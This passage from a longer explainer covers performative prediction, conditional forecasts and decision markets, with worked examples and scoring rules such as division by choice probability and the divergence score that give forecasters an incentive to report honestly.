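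Ordinary retraining tends to produce stable forecasts. A developer publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens and makes that frequency the next forecast, without considering how a different forecast would have changed the data. In the example, starting from 0%, the forecasts are 21%, 27.3% and 29.2%, and they approach 30% because each round removes 70% of the remaining distance. "Performative Prediction" (2020) proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point when the model's influence on the data is weak compared with the curvature of the loss.

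In the bank-run example, the starting point decides the result. A first forecast of 50% leads to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and eventually to 10%. A first forecast of 70% leads to 71.8%, then 73.8%, and eventually to 90%. 60% is also a fixed point, but retraining moves away from it after the slightest disturbance. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in retraining AI predictors this way, because the system doesn't select among fixed points to improve its score. However, what happens to the bank then depends on where training happened to start. A later section discusses how developers might choose the fixed point.

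### When people react strongly

Retraining can fail when forecasts strongly influence outcomes. In the Covid example, it alternates forever between forecasting no wave and forecasting a wave with certainty. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a better method could succeed where retraining fails. It proves that once the influence is slightly above the level at which retraining is sure to converge, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which computer scientists expect no efficient method. This holds even for a quadratic loss and linear reactions. The difficulty comes from models with many parameters. For a single yes-or-no forecast and a continuous reaction, one can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

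Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They use *no-regret* learning methods, whose average loss in the long run is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. They prove that a random choice among the models such a method has produced is approximately stable however people react, even if their reactions change abruptly.

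In the Covid example, a forecaster could publish the average of all past outcomes instead of only the latest one. Her forecasts would soon alternate between 50% and slightly more than 50%, and waves would occur half the time. No constant forecast would have had a lower loss on those outcomes. Yet a wave follows every forecast of exactly 50% and never follows the slightly higher ones, so each forecast is badly wrong on its own. A stable random mixture therefore guarantees less than a fixed point does.

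In 2025, Perdomo proved a related result for predictions that affect outcomes but not the characteristics of the people concerned. He showed that a forecaster can efficiently find randomised predictions that match outcomes on average, both overall and across many groups of people and levels of the forecast, without assuming that reactions are continuous. The 1954 results had shown that correct forecasts exist, but not how to find them. Perdomo also proved that such predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose each student's chance of graduating ends up equal to whatever the school predicts. Predicting 50% for everyone would be correct but would not help identify who will graduate. Predictions of 0% or 100% would be just as correct and far more informative.

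Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large predictions can keep retraining stable even when predictions strongly influence outcomes. His example is a video platform that displays a video more prominently if it predicts a long watch time. Suppose a video's quality alone would earn it 10 minutes, and each predicted minute adds two minutes of actual watch time. Starting from a prediction of zero, plain retraining predicts 10 minutes, then 30, then 70, growing without limit. If the developer adds a penalty of three times the square of the prediction, the predictions become 2.5, 3.75 and 4.4 minutes, and settle at 5.

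The settled predictions are proportional to quality, so they can rank videos if the feedback is equally strong for all of them. But they aren't accurate, since a video predicted to get 5 minutes of viewing gets 20. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties for eliciting honest forecasts, because a penalty makes a scoring rule improper even when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a strong penalty may remove the meaningful stable points.

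Hardt offers another method that does recover the accurate forecast when reactions are linear and don't change over time. In the example with the fixed point at 30%, the first two retraining steps raise the forecast by 21 points and then by 6.3. Dividing the second step by the first gives the slope of the reaction, 0.3, and dividing the first step by 1 − 0.3 gives the fixed point, 30%. The developer needs no further rounds. The calculation works even when the slope is above 1 and retraining would never settle, as long as the result is a possible forecast. If people's reactions change between rounds, the ratio no longer gives the slope.

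## Asking what each option would cause

Boeken and colleagues show that a pair of forecasts can be correct in the Covid-19 example, although no single forecast can: a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The policymakers then choose distancing and no wave comes, as the forecaster predicted for that option. Both forecasts would also have been correct if the policymakers had decided against distancing.

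A designer first has to decide what to ask the expert. Conditional predictions, which describe what would happen under each option, can stop a forecast from undermining its own accuracy, but only under certain conditions. Even an honest conditional prediction can favour the wrong option.

### When all the influence goes through the option

Boeken and colleagues call an outcome *forecast-invariant*, given the option taken, if its probability under each option is the same whatever the expert reports. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision-maker's choice of option and no hidden factor influences both the option and the outcome.

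They also prove a kind of converse. If the option leaves open any path from the forecast to the outcome, the causal diagram, which shows what influences what but not how strongly, isn't enough to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists. For example, suppose people react directly to the forecasts, whatever the government does. If either forecast gives a wave as certain, they stay at home, which prevents the wave. Otherwise they go out and cause one. No pair of forecasts can then be correct. Real people may react mildly enough to leave a fixed point, as in the bank-run example, but the diagram alone isn't enough to establish that.

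Forecast-invariance also makes retraining much simpler. If the chance of a wave under each policy doesn't depend on the forecast, a developer with enough data learns the right frequencies in the first round, and later rounds don't change them. Boeken and colleagues prove this for models flexible enough to represent the truth, as long as every option keeps some chance of being taken.

### Options described too coarsely

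"Distancing" could mean a strict lockdown or mild advice. Suppose the government orders a lockdown if the forecast chance of a wave under distancing is at least 50%, and the lockdown cuts the true chance to 10%. If the forecast is lower, the government only issues advice, and the true chance is 60%. No forecast for "distancing" can be correct, because a forecast of 60% leads to a lockdown and a forecast of 10% leads to advice. The expert can avoid this by giving separate forecasts of 10% under a lockdown and 60% under advice.

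Besides the policy, each option has to include anything else the forecast might change. If the forecast might also frighten people into staying at home, the expert can forecast the wave for each combination of policy and public caution, since Boeken and colleagues allow conditioning on several factors at once. But three policies and three levels of caution make nine forecasts, and only one can ever be checked against what happens. The government also controls only the policy, so to use the forecasts it needs to know how cautious people will be under each policy, which may again depend on what the expert publishes.

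Some forecasters avoid the problem by predicting only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that kept to horizons too brief for new public health measures to have much effect. Such forecasts are useful for planning next week's hospital beds, but they don't help in choosing a measure meant to change the outcome. Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance "may be hard to motivate" in practice.

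### An honest forecast that favours the wrong option

A different problem arises when a hidden factor influences both which option is chosen and the outcome. Suppose a company's board is deciding whether to fire its chief executive. A private audit of her work is equally likely to be good or bad, and the board will fire her only if it's bad. The expert knows all of this except the audit's result.

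| Audit | Share price if she stays | Share price if the board fires her | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 120 | 130 | Keeps her |
| Bad | 80 | 90 | Fires her |
| Average | 100 | 110 | |

Firing her adds 10 to the share price whether the audit is good or bad. But the board keeps her only after a good audit, so an expert asked for the price if she stays would honestly answer 120. The honest answer if the board fires her is 90. The forecasts therefore make keeping her look better by 30. This gap is the difference of 40 between companies with good and bad audits, which firing does not cause, minus the 10 that firing adds.

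Accuracy scoring rewards these misleading answers. The conditional forecasts of 120 and 90 are always exactly right. If the expert instead reports what each option would cause on average, 100 and 110, she is always wrong by 20. Unlike the expert in the television example, she can make the worse option look better without lying.

The forecasts also stop being correct if the board follows them. Suppose the board reads the forecasts of 120 and 90 and decides to keep the chief executive regardless of the audit. The average share price is then 100, and after a bad audit it is 80 instead of the 90 it could have been. The forecast of 120 was right only while the board ignored it, so the share price given the option isn't forecast-invariant.

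The simplest remedy is to show the expert the audit before asking. She will then answer 120 and 130 after a good audit, or 80 and 90 after a bad one, and both pairs correctly favour firing.

AI forecasters run into the same difficulty. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 about a pause on training the most advanced AI systems. The model put the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages at about 62% if the United States legislated a pause before the end of 2026, and at about 8% if it didn't. It had reasoned that such a law had only a 1.5% chance of passing and would probably take a major shock to pass, and that the same shock would account for the damages. FutureSearch considers the answer well reasoned but the question wrong, since a policymaker who saw only the two probabilities might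 conclude that a pause is extremely dangerous.

### The dispute over futarchy

The debate about what conditional forecasts mean is most developed for decision markets, which cancel bets on options that are not taken. Hanson calls government by such markets *futarchy*, and he calls the gap between conditional and causal estimates *decision selection bias*. He has known about this bias since at least 2002, when his slides *Conditional Markets* listed it among the potential problems. The slides also include firing a chief executive among the decisions that a market might inform.

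*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) uses an example in which voters want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a nuclear attack by North Korea more likely. In four of seven equally likely scenarios, Kim Jong-Un keeps power. Each candidate wins two of these, and an attack follows one of each candidate's wins. In the other three, Kim loses power and there is no attack. Bush wins two of these and Clinton wins the third. The choice of president makes no difference, so the chance of an attack is 2/7 whoever the voters install. But an attack happens in one of the three scenarios Clinton wins and one of the four Bush wins, so the market prices imply a risk of 1/3 with Clinton and 1/4 with Bush.

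One way to correct this is to run separate markets for the cases where Kim stays and where he falls, and weight the answers by the chance of each. Anders_H doubts that this is practical, because the number of markets multiplies with each hidden factor and traders will disagree about which factors matter. The method also fails in the audit example, because the board never keeps the chief executive after a bad audit, so the organiser would always cancel the bets on that combination.

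Anders_H also describes a procedure that would work in theory, in which the voters commit absolutely to installing whichever candidate the closing prices favour. Kim's position can then affect who becomes president only through the prices. In the audit example, suppose the board commits to following the market and no trader has seen the audit. Traders then can't learn anything about the audit from whether the board fires the chief executive, so they price the shares at 100 if she stays and 110 if she goes, and the board fires her.

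### News that arrives before the decision

Later critics argue that the bias persists even when the market decides. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compared conditional markets to observational studies, which show correlation but not causation. In 2025 Dynomight gave an example with two coins, which Hanson analyses in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*.

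Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. A day before the market closes, the organiser reveals which way coin B lands. At the close, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price. A contract on that coin pays $1 for heads and nothing for tails, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

Before the reveal, a trader should be willing to pay almost $1 for a contract on coin B. If the reveal shows that B always lands heads, the contract's price rises, the organiser flips B and the contract pays $1. If it shows that B always lands tails, the price falls, the organiser flips A and the trader gets her money back. When Bolton Bailey ran the experiment, traders bid B far above A, even though A was more likely to land heads.

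But this market still leads to a good decision. By the close, everyone knows which kind of coin B is. The organiser flips B if it always lands heads and A otherwise, so the chance of heads is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84%. The early prices would mislead anyone who acted on them, but under the rules the organiser acts on the closing prices.

Dynomight's second version removes this protection by making the time of the decision random. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market at once, a 2 reveals the nature of coin B, and any other number changes nothing. The decision is therefore equally likely to come before or after the reveal. If a trader pays p for a contract on B and B has the higher price, her expected profit is

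0.5(0.59 − p) + 0.5 × 0.59(1 − p).

The first term covers a surprise close, after which the organiser flips B without knowing what it is. The second covers a reveal, after which she either wins $1 or gets a refund. She breaks even on average at a price of about 74 cents, well above the 60-cent value of a contract on A. So if the market closes by surprise, the organiser flips B, the worse coin.

Here the loss is only one percentage point, but the same formula allows worse mistakes. If coin B had only a 45% chance of being always heads, its contract would still be worth about 62 cents, and if the market closed without warning, the organiser would flip coin B instead of a coin with a 60% chance of heads.

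Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in both versions. He says the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and can influence a decision made later. Anders_H gave much the same timeline in 2015, when a reader asked how the election example was supposed to work. The two sides largely agree about the mechanism but dispute how often an organisation can avoid that sequence.

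For decisions with uncertain timing, Hanson proposes holding a market just before each moment when the decision could be made, with "wait" as one of the options. In the coin example, the options would be flipping A now, flipping B now and waiting. A contract on flipping B now is worth 59 cents, because its price no longer reflects a possible reveal. If waiting costs nothing, a contract on waiting is worth about 84 cents. The coarse-options problem also explains why the original market went wrong, since a bet on "coin B" covered both flipping it blindly and flipping it after good news.

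### What the impossibility proof establishes

Critics of futarchy have also proved that no payout formula makes traders bid what they believe an option would cause. Suppose a trader pays x for a contract, the market closes at price y, and the outcome is z. Her payout can be any function of these three numbers, except that she gets x back if y is below some threshold.

Suppose two traders are betting on what the share price will be if the board fires the chief executive. Both think there is a 50% chance that the contract's price will clear the threshold, and both expect a share price of 130 in that case. If it doesn't clear the threshold, one thinks firing her would have led to a share price of 90, and the other thinks 50. On average, they expect firing her to lead to share prices of 110 and 90, respectively. But they disagree only about the case in which both get refunds, so they expect the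 same payout from every possible bid, and no formula can give them a reason to bid differently.

This is close to the argument about Ann and Ben, who disagreed only about a show that would never air. It is correct, but it applies only to bids made while the traders are still unsure whether the contract will clear the threshold. If they have nothing left to learn before the close, they are no longer unsure, and this kind of disagreement can't arise. The proof also doesn't show that the market will choose the wrong option, because an organisation can make the right choice without knowing exactly how bad the rejected option would have been.

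The critics have a better case when traders hold different information and place their final orders at about the same time. Each trader then bids before learning what the others know, and the option wins only if the others also favour it. This recreates Hanson's sequence in the last seconds of trading. *Decision Selection Bias*, an essay on Hanson's blog, suggests measuring prices over a short, announced period and paying extra for information just before that period. That should shrink the bias, though nobody has shown by how much.

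### Could the market create its own bias?

Some critics go further and call futarchy parasitic on the organisation it governs. They imagine a proposal to build an enormous bronze bull in Times Square, which would do slightly more harm than good. Traders come to believe that a country approves such extravagance only in good times. They therefore bet that national welfare will be high if the proposal passes and low if it fails, so it passes. The critics say this belief sustains itself even among rational traders who know that the bull is a waste.

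Suppose, for example, that welfare is 120 in good times and 80 in bad times, which are equally likely, and that the bull lowers welfare by 5 either way. Traders who associate the bull with good times will price approval at 115 and rejection at 80. But if the prices are the same in good and bad times, the market approves the bull in bad times too. Welfare after approval is then 115 or 75, an average of 95, so anyone who paid 115 loses 20 on average. Once the price of approval has fallen to 95, a trader can buy rejection contracts at 80 and keep buying until rejection wins, which makes the contracts worth 100 on average.

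The belief would be correct only if the closing prices favoured the bull in good times and not otherwise. But then a trader who saw the bull ahead near the close could infer that times were good, and that rejection would produce 120 and approval 115. She could again profit by buying rejection contracts until rejection won. The mathematical version of the critics' argument leaves this out because it assumes a fixed link between approval and good times instead of deriving the link from how people trade.

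But the trader makes this profit only if she moves the price far enough to change the decision. If she buys a few contracts and the bull still wins, she gets a refund and has tied up her money for nothing. A market with little trading in the losing option could therefore stay stuck on a bad choice. For the same reason, an organisation shouldn't rely much on the price of an option that everyone expects to lose.

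### How often the conditions hold

*Decision Selection Bias* argues that the bias rarely reverses the advice. In its hypothetical case, a board knows exactly what the shares would be worth with and without the chief executive, while traders know only that the two values lie somewhere in an oval on a graph. One shape of oval makes the market recommend keeping her when the traders' own information favours firing her, but most of the other shapes in the paper do not. The case assumes that the board always picks the better option, so it doesn't cover boards like the one in the audit example, which wrongly keeps the chief executive after a good audit. It also isn't evidence about how real organisations decide.

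Hanson's main remedies are to let the market decide directly, or else to let people with the decision-makers' information trade and to announce the timing of the decision just before making it. He also suggests randomly rejecting some changes that the market favours; the next section covers random choice. If an insider who has seen the audit can trade, prices will reflect what the audit found. But a director who can trade and vote may be tempted to vote for whatever makes her bets pay off. Announcing the timing is easier for a board with a scheduled vote than for a government responding to a crisis, when news keeps arriving until the last moment.

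Letting the market decide requires everyone with power over the decision to give up that power. Anders_H points out that they must also settle on a single measure of success in advance, since they can't promise to follow two measures that might conflict. The method works only for one's own decisions. A reader commenting on *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw*, a defence of decision markets, gives the example of someone who wants to know what would happen if Apple sued him, but who can't commit Apple to following a market.

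A decision-maker who consults a single expert can meet the conditions more easily, because she can tell the expert what she knows and ask just before she acts. FutureSearch designs its AI forecasting service for this situation. It requires one specific person who supplies the context and will soon make a decision that is hard to reverse. The company instructs its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with her and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical, including how other people would respond to it.

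Grantmaking meets these requirements well, since a funder has the application and can't easily take the money back. The example of a pause on AI training does not meet them, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it hasn't fixed that example. FutureSearch's evidence that the forecasts are causal comes mostly from reading the AI's written reasoning. The underlying forecaster's published track record can't show whether they are causal, because nobody observes what a funded project would have achieved without the grant.

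## Correcting the score for which option was taken

Even when the question is well posed, the television expert is tempted to get the more predictable show on air. A designer can remove this temptation and still pay only for accuracy. One method gives every show some chance of airing and pays more for forecasts about shows that were unlikely to air. Another estimates how unpredictable the outcome was and subtracts that estimate from the expert's penalty.

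### Dividing by the chance of being chosen

The first method comes from *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011). The expert gives a forecast for each option. The decision-maker uses the forecasts to assign every option a nonzero probability, then draws one option at random using those probabilities. After seeing the outcome, she scores the forecast for that option with an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule and divides the score by the option's probability in the draw.

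Suppose the broadcaster gives the better-looking show a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance. If the expert reports honestly, their expected Brier score is as follows.

| Show drawn | Probability | Expected score | Score after division | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | −0.25 | −0.278 | −0.25 |
| B | 10% | −0.1875 | −1.875 | −0.1875 |

The total is −0.4375. If the expert reports 20% for A instead, B has the 90% chance of being chosen and A the 10% chance. Her forecast for A has an expected score of −0.34, which becomes −3.4 when divided by A's 10% chance and contributes −0.34 to the total. B still contributes −0.1875. The lie therefore lowers the total by 0.09, to −0.5275, and 0.09 is the square of her 30-point error about A.

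The probabilities cancel in every case. If an option is chosen with probability r and its forecast has an expected score of s, the option contributes r × (s/r) = s to the expected total. The expected total is therefore the sum of the expected scores for all the options, as if the broadcaster could air both shows and check both forecasts. The expert can still change the probabilities, but she gains nothing by doing so. She can raise the total only by improving her forecasts, and under a strictly proper rule she does that best by reporting honestly.

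Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will concentrate on those. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the mark by that chance, so that a student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had graded everything.

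Without the division, the same lie would score better than honesty, with the expert expecting −0.203 from reporting 20% for A and −0.244 from reporting honestly. The division also makes honesty score better than reporting 40% for both shows in the earlier example with the 40% bar and partly random choice. The expected total there is now −0.4375 for honesty and −0.47 for the lie.

Dividing an ordinary score is the simplest such rule. Others come from a version of the tangent-line construction for ordinary scoring rules that uses a convex function of all the forecasts together. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) derives ordinary scoring rules, rules for decisions and truthful auctions from a single theorem. In each case, the participant's expected reward is a linear function of her true belief, so the reward for honesty must be a convex function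 of that belief.

### Why every option needs a chance

Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a scoring rule can make a decision market strictly proper if and only if every option has a positive probability of being taken after every possible final report. The division shows that this condition is sufficient. It is necessary because, as in the argument about Ann and Ben, no payment formula can distinguish between two traders who disagree only about an option that has no chance of being taken.

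There is a small exception when a single expert's report sets the probabilities. A strictly proper rule can then give some option no chance of being chosen after certain isolated reports, but there are always reports arbitrarily close to these after which every option has a chance. Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone will find this exception useful.

The theorem also assumes that a trader might know which option the final report will rule out. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a setting in which people report simultaneously, without seeing the reports they will be judged against. Under some technical conditions, each person then thinks that any decision is possible, even though the reports fully determine the decision. Their uncertainty about one another makes strict properness possible without a random draw.

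### What the draw costs

With a 10% chance of airing B, the broadcaster's chance of a hit falls from 50% to 47.5%, because one time in ten she airs a show that is 25 percentage points less likely to succeed. She can reduce this loss by lowering the chance of airing B, but then the payments grow.

Suppose the fee before division is $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier penalty, and B has a 5% chance of airing. An honest expert receives $789 if A airs. If B airs, she receives $18,750 if it fails and $8,750 if it succeeds. Her expected fee is $1,562.50, and more than half of it comes from the 5% chance that B airs. The broadcaster could instead pay a flat fee and deduct the divided penalty, but then the expert might owe a lot, since the deduction would be $11,250 if B aired and succeeded.

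The mechanism assumes that the expert does not mind this risk. An expert who does mind would care about how likely each payment is as well as the average payment, so the probabilities would no longer cancel.

Chen and colleagues proved that the decision-maker's possible loss has no upper limit if the probability of any option can come arbitrarily close to zero. They therefore suggest starting from a budget. For each option, the decision-maker takes the largest payment it could require, before that payment is divided by the option's probability, and divides it by her budget. The result is the lowest probability she can afford to give that option. She then adds all the remaining probability to the option she prefers.

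In the example, the fee before division never exceeds $1,000, so a budget of $20,000 covers any payment if each show has at least a 5% chance of airing. The better of two shows can then air 95% of the time, but the best of ten can air only 55% of the time because the other nine take up 45%. More than twenty shows can't each have a 5% chance, so $20,000 may not cover every payment.

The broadcaster could cut the basic fee to $100, which would let her lower the minimum to 0.5%. But the expert would then lose an average of only $9, instead of $90, by reporting 20% for A. For a given budget, a stronger incentive to be honest requires a greater chance of taking a bad option.

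The decision-maker also has to act on the draw. Chen and colleagues give the example of a project manager who asks which of two developers is more likely to finish on time. To use the mechanism, she must sometimes hire the one she now believes is slower. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior" and expect that decision markets will need a more credible design before organisations adopt them.

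If the expert doubts that the decision-maker will follow the random draw, she again has an incentive to misreport. Suppose she expects the broadcaster to ignore any draw that favours the worse-looking show, but still divide the score by 0.9. Her expected score is then −0.278 if she reports honestly and −0.208 if she understates A to get B on air.

The broadcaster can drop an intolerable option before asking for forecasts, but then she cannot reward accurate forecasts about it. The mechanism suits repeated decisions with modest stakes much better than a single decision in which one option might be a disaster. Some organisations already assign options at random to learn what works, and for them the draw adds little burden. A later section discusses such trials as a check on the expert.

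### The correction in a decision market

In a market, the organiser pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. A trader therefore wants the decision-maker to take the option whose forecast she has improved most, even if its outcome is hard to predict.

Chen and colleagues show this with their energy company. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the max rule selects wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also reports that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which she considers the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 under a quadratic score twice as large as the Brier score.

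If the company instead chooses its investment at random and divides each trader's reward by the probability of choosing that investment, she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The false report about wind would lower her expected reward by 0.32, leaving her with an expected loss of about 0.10.

Traders don't know the final probabilities when they trade, because later traders can still change the forecasts. But the probabilities cancel whatever they turn out to be, so traders only need to trust that no option will end up with zero probability. The organiser can therefore wait for the final forecasts before choosing the probabilities, as long as she uses the same ones for the draw and the payments.

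As in an ordinary prediction market, someone who expects to trade again might still mislead the others first and profit from correcting them later. If what traders know about each option has no bearing on the others, existing results for prediction markets apply, and the final forecasts reflect everything the traders know. But some information, such as knowledge of future electricity prices, bears on both solar and wind. In 2014, Chen and colleagues left open when a market would combine all the traders' information in such cases.

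### Trading shares instead of reporting probabilities

Most people who have used a prediction market have traded shares rather than reported lists of probabilities. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts the mechanism to shares. An ordinary share pays $1 if the event happens. In the adapted market, if the draw selects an option and it succeeds, a share in its success pays $1 divided by the option's probability in the draw. Otherwise the share pays nothing, and buyers get no refund if the draw selects another option.

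If B has a 10% chance of being chosen in the draw, a share in its success pays $10 when B is chosen and succeeds. A trader who thinks B would succeed 25% of the time expects the share to pay 0.1 × 0.25 × $10 = $0.25. The price can therefore be read as the probability that B would succeed if chosen, as in an ordinary prediction market.

Wang and Pfeiffer prove that a trader who moves the forecasts by a given amount has the same expected profit as in the market that scores reports. The two markets differ in who bears the risk. In their example, two options both start at a 50% forecast. A trader moves the first to 88% by buying two shares in its success, and the second to 27% by buying one share in its failure. The worst possible losses in dollars depend on the second option's chance of being drawn.

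| Market | Second option's chance | Trader's worst loss | Organiser's worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored reports | 10% | 6.20 | 3.80 |
| Shares | 10% | 2.05 | 7.95 |
| Scored reports | 1% | 62.01 | 37.99 |
| Shares | 1% | 2.05 | 97.95 |

In the share market, traders can never lose more than they paid for their shares, so the organiser has no debts to collect. But the organiser can't know her worst loss beforehand. In an ordinary prediction market, heavy buying pushes the price of a share towards $1, so the organiser takes in nearly as much for each extra share as she might have to pay out. In the share market, each extra share in an option with a 10% chance of being taken brings in at most $1, but she may have to pay out $10 for it, and traders can buy as many as they like.

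Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that the organiser could pass this risk to insurers. An insurer would receive money for each option beforehand and pay out the divided amount if the draw selected that option. This is a fair lottery that gives no information about whether the option will succeed, so it leaves the forecasts unchanged. With insurance, the organiser could afford to give bad options smaller chances, although a real insurer would charge a fee.

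### Evidence from experiments

Few studies have tested decision markets with real traders. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, recruited participants online to trade on two urns of 100 balls. Each urn held either 32 or 68 black balls, and participants knew how many. The decision-maker wanted to draw a black ball and used the market prices to choose an urn. Some participants traded under the max rule, and others under a random rule that favoured the urn with the higher price.

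Participants manipulated the prices only when they traded alone and the prices completely or almost completely determined the choice. Manipulation disappeared when a second trader took part, because nobody could be sure of making the last trade. The random rule, which the researchers tried only with lone traders, did not reduce manipulation and led to more wrong choices. It is unclear how far this result counts against the mechanism of Chen and colleagues, because the description of the random treatment doesn't specify whether the researchers divided payments by the probability of the chosen urn. Without that division, theory doesn't predict that a random rule will make traders honest.

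ElKashef (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a laboratory experiment in which each participant held only part of the information. The markets combined that information, and how well they did so depended on whether the decision rule gave traders a reason to be honest. ElKashef knew of only two earlier experimental studies.

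A random rule may also spread the rewards more evenly. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated three learning programs that reported one after another. The max rule and a random rule led to about equally good decisions, but the first program had a much higher expected score than the others under the max rule, while all three earned similar amounts under the random rule.

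### Subtracting the unpredictability

Boeken and colleagues propose a correction that can work without random choice. If the decision-maker could subtract the unpredictability term, p(1 − p), from the expert's expected Brier penalty, only the squared error (f − p)² would remain, and the expert would gain nothing from an event that is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues call this remainder the *divergence*. When there are several options, they average the divergences, weighting each by how often the decision-maker takes that option.

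Their Theorem 5 applies when a correct forecast exists for every option that might be taken. If the underlying scoring rule is strictly proper, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecasts for all those options are correct. An expert who wants to minimise the divergence will therefore be honest about every option that might be taken.

The theorem also covers published forecasts that change people's behaviour. In the earlier example where the expert did best by publishing 15% instead of the fixed point of 30%, the divergence is 0.011 for 15% and zero for 30%, so she now prefers the honest forecast. But the divergence is zero at every fixed point, so it can't help choose among several, such as the three in the bank-run example.

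The difficulty is that the decision-maker doesn't know p, and if she did, she wouldn't need the expert. She has to estimate the divergence from repeated outcomes under the same forecasts. Suppose she takes an option n times and it succeeds in a fraction m of them. For a forecast f, the estimate is

(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The first term compares the forecast with the observed frequency. Alone, it would be too large on average, because the frequency varies by chance even when the forecast is right. The second term removes exactly this excess on average. If the decision-maker takes more than one option, she averages the options' estimates, weighting each by the number of times she took that option.

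For example, suppose the expert correctly forecasts 50% for an option that the decision-maker takes twice. Half the time, the two outcomes are the same, and the estimate is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. The other half, they differ, and the estimate is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The average is zero, as it should be. If the expert forecasts 20% instead, the estimate is 0.64 after two successes, 0.04 after two failures and −0.16 after one of each. The average is 0.09, the square of her error of 0.3.

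Individual estimates can be badly wrong, and even negative, but an expert who maximises her expected score cares only about the average. Two observations of each option taken are therefore enough in theory. One is not enough, because the formula then divides zero by zero, and a single success looks the same whether the option succeeds half the time or always.

This requirement rules out many important decisions. A company fires its chief executive once, and a bank run doesn't repeat under identical conditions. The method suits decisions such as choosing a treatment for many similar patients using one set of forecasts. Random choice makes the requirement harder to meet. If an option has a 10% chance of being chosen in each of ten cases, the probability that it is chosen exactly once is 39%.

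Boeken and colleagues tested the estimates on simulated data, using the 40% bar with a random choice one time in three. They compared the correct forecasts of 50% and 25% with false ones of 70% and 45%, for samples of 2 to 46 observations. The formula above gave the right answer on average at every sample size. A simpler estimate, which omits the second term, was biased in small samples, and the bias shrank as the samples grew. The bias equals p(1 − p)/n, so it brings back some of the reward for predictable events. With ten observations, an honest expert would expect a penalty of 0.025 if the broadcaster always took A and 0.019 if she always took B. The simulations did not test how experts respond to the scores.

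### No reason to lie, but no reason to prefer A

With the max rule and the divergence score, an honest expert gets A on air and has an expected penalty of zero. If she reports 20% for A and 25% for B, B airs, and her expected penalty is still zero because her forecast for B is correct. She no longer gains by getting the worse show on air, but she doesn't lose either, so a small side interest in B, or even carelessness about A, could decide which show airs.

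Random choice gives her a reason to be honest about both shows. If the better-looking show has a 90% chance of airing, the same lie leaves A with a 10% chance, and her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009. Honesty has no expected penalty, so it is now strictly better. But 0.009 is only a tenth of what she would expect to lose by lying if the broadcaster divided the score by the probability. If A's chance after the lie were 1%, the expected penalty would be only 0.0009. The divergence score avoids enormous payments for rarely chosen options, but it gives the expert little reason to be careful about them.

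The two corrections also need different information. To divide the score, the decision-maker must know the probability of each choice. She knows it if she runs the draw herself, but if the choice emerges from a committee or from many people's reactions, she has to estimate it. Boeken and colleagues don't know whether an unbiased estimate of the divided score exists in that case. The divergence score requires only repeated outcomes, not these probabilities.

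The divergence score also retains some value when the choice of show isn't random. If the broadcaster applies the 40% bar strictly, the show that airs had a 100% chance of airing given the report, so dividing by that probability changes nothing and the expert still gains by reporting 40% for both shows. Under the divergence score, that report gets B on air with a forecast 15 points too high, for an expected penalty of 0.0225, while an honest report has a penalty of zero. The expert therefore reports honestly about the show that airs, although she still has no reason to care whether it is the better one.

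## Paying the expert from the decision-maker's results

Neither correction in the previous section suits a broadcaster who has only one slot to fill and wants to air the better show for certain. Dividing the score would require her to sometimes air the worse show, and estimating the divergence would take repeated outcomes. But she can still get an honest answer by giving the expert a stake in the show's success.

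Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule does this when the only outcomes are success and failure. If the expert forecasts a probability p for the show that airs, she earns 1 − (1 − p)² if it succeeds and −p² if it fails. An honest expert therefore expects

p(2p − p²) − (1 − p)p² = p².

In the television example, this amount rises with p, so she wants the show with the higher p to air.

| Report for A | Report for B | Show that airs | Expected pay |
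|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | 0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | 0.0625 |
| 50% (true) | 51% (false) | B | −0.005 |

At $1,000 per unit, getting B on air costs the expert $187.50 on average, whereas under the Brier score it earned her an extra $62.50. She also has a reason to be accurate about the show that airs. If she believes its chance is p but reports r, her expected pay falls by (r − p)², as under the Brier score.

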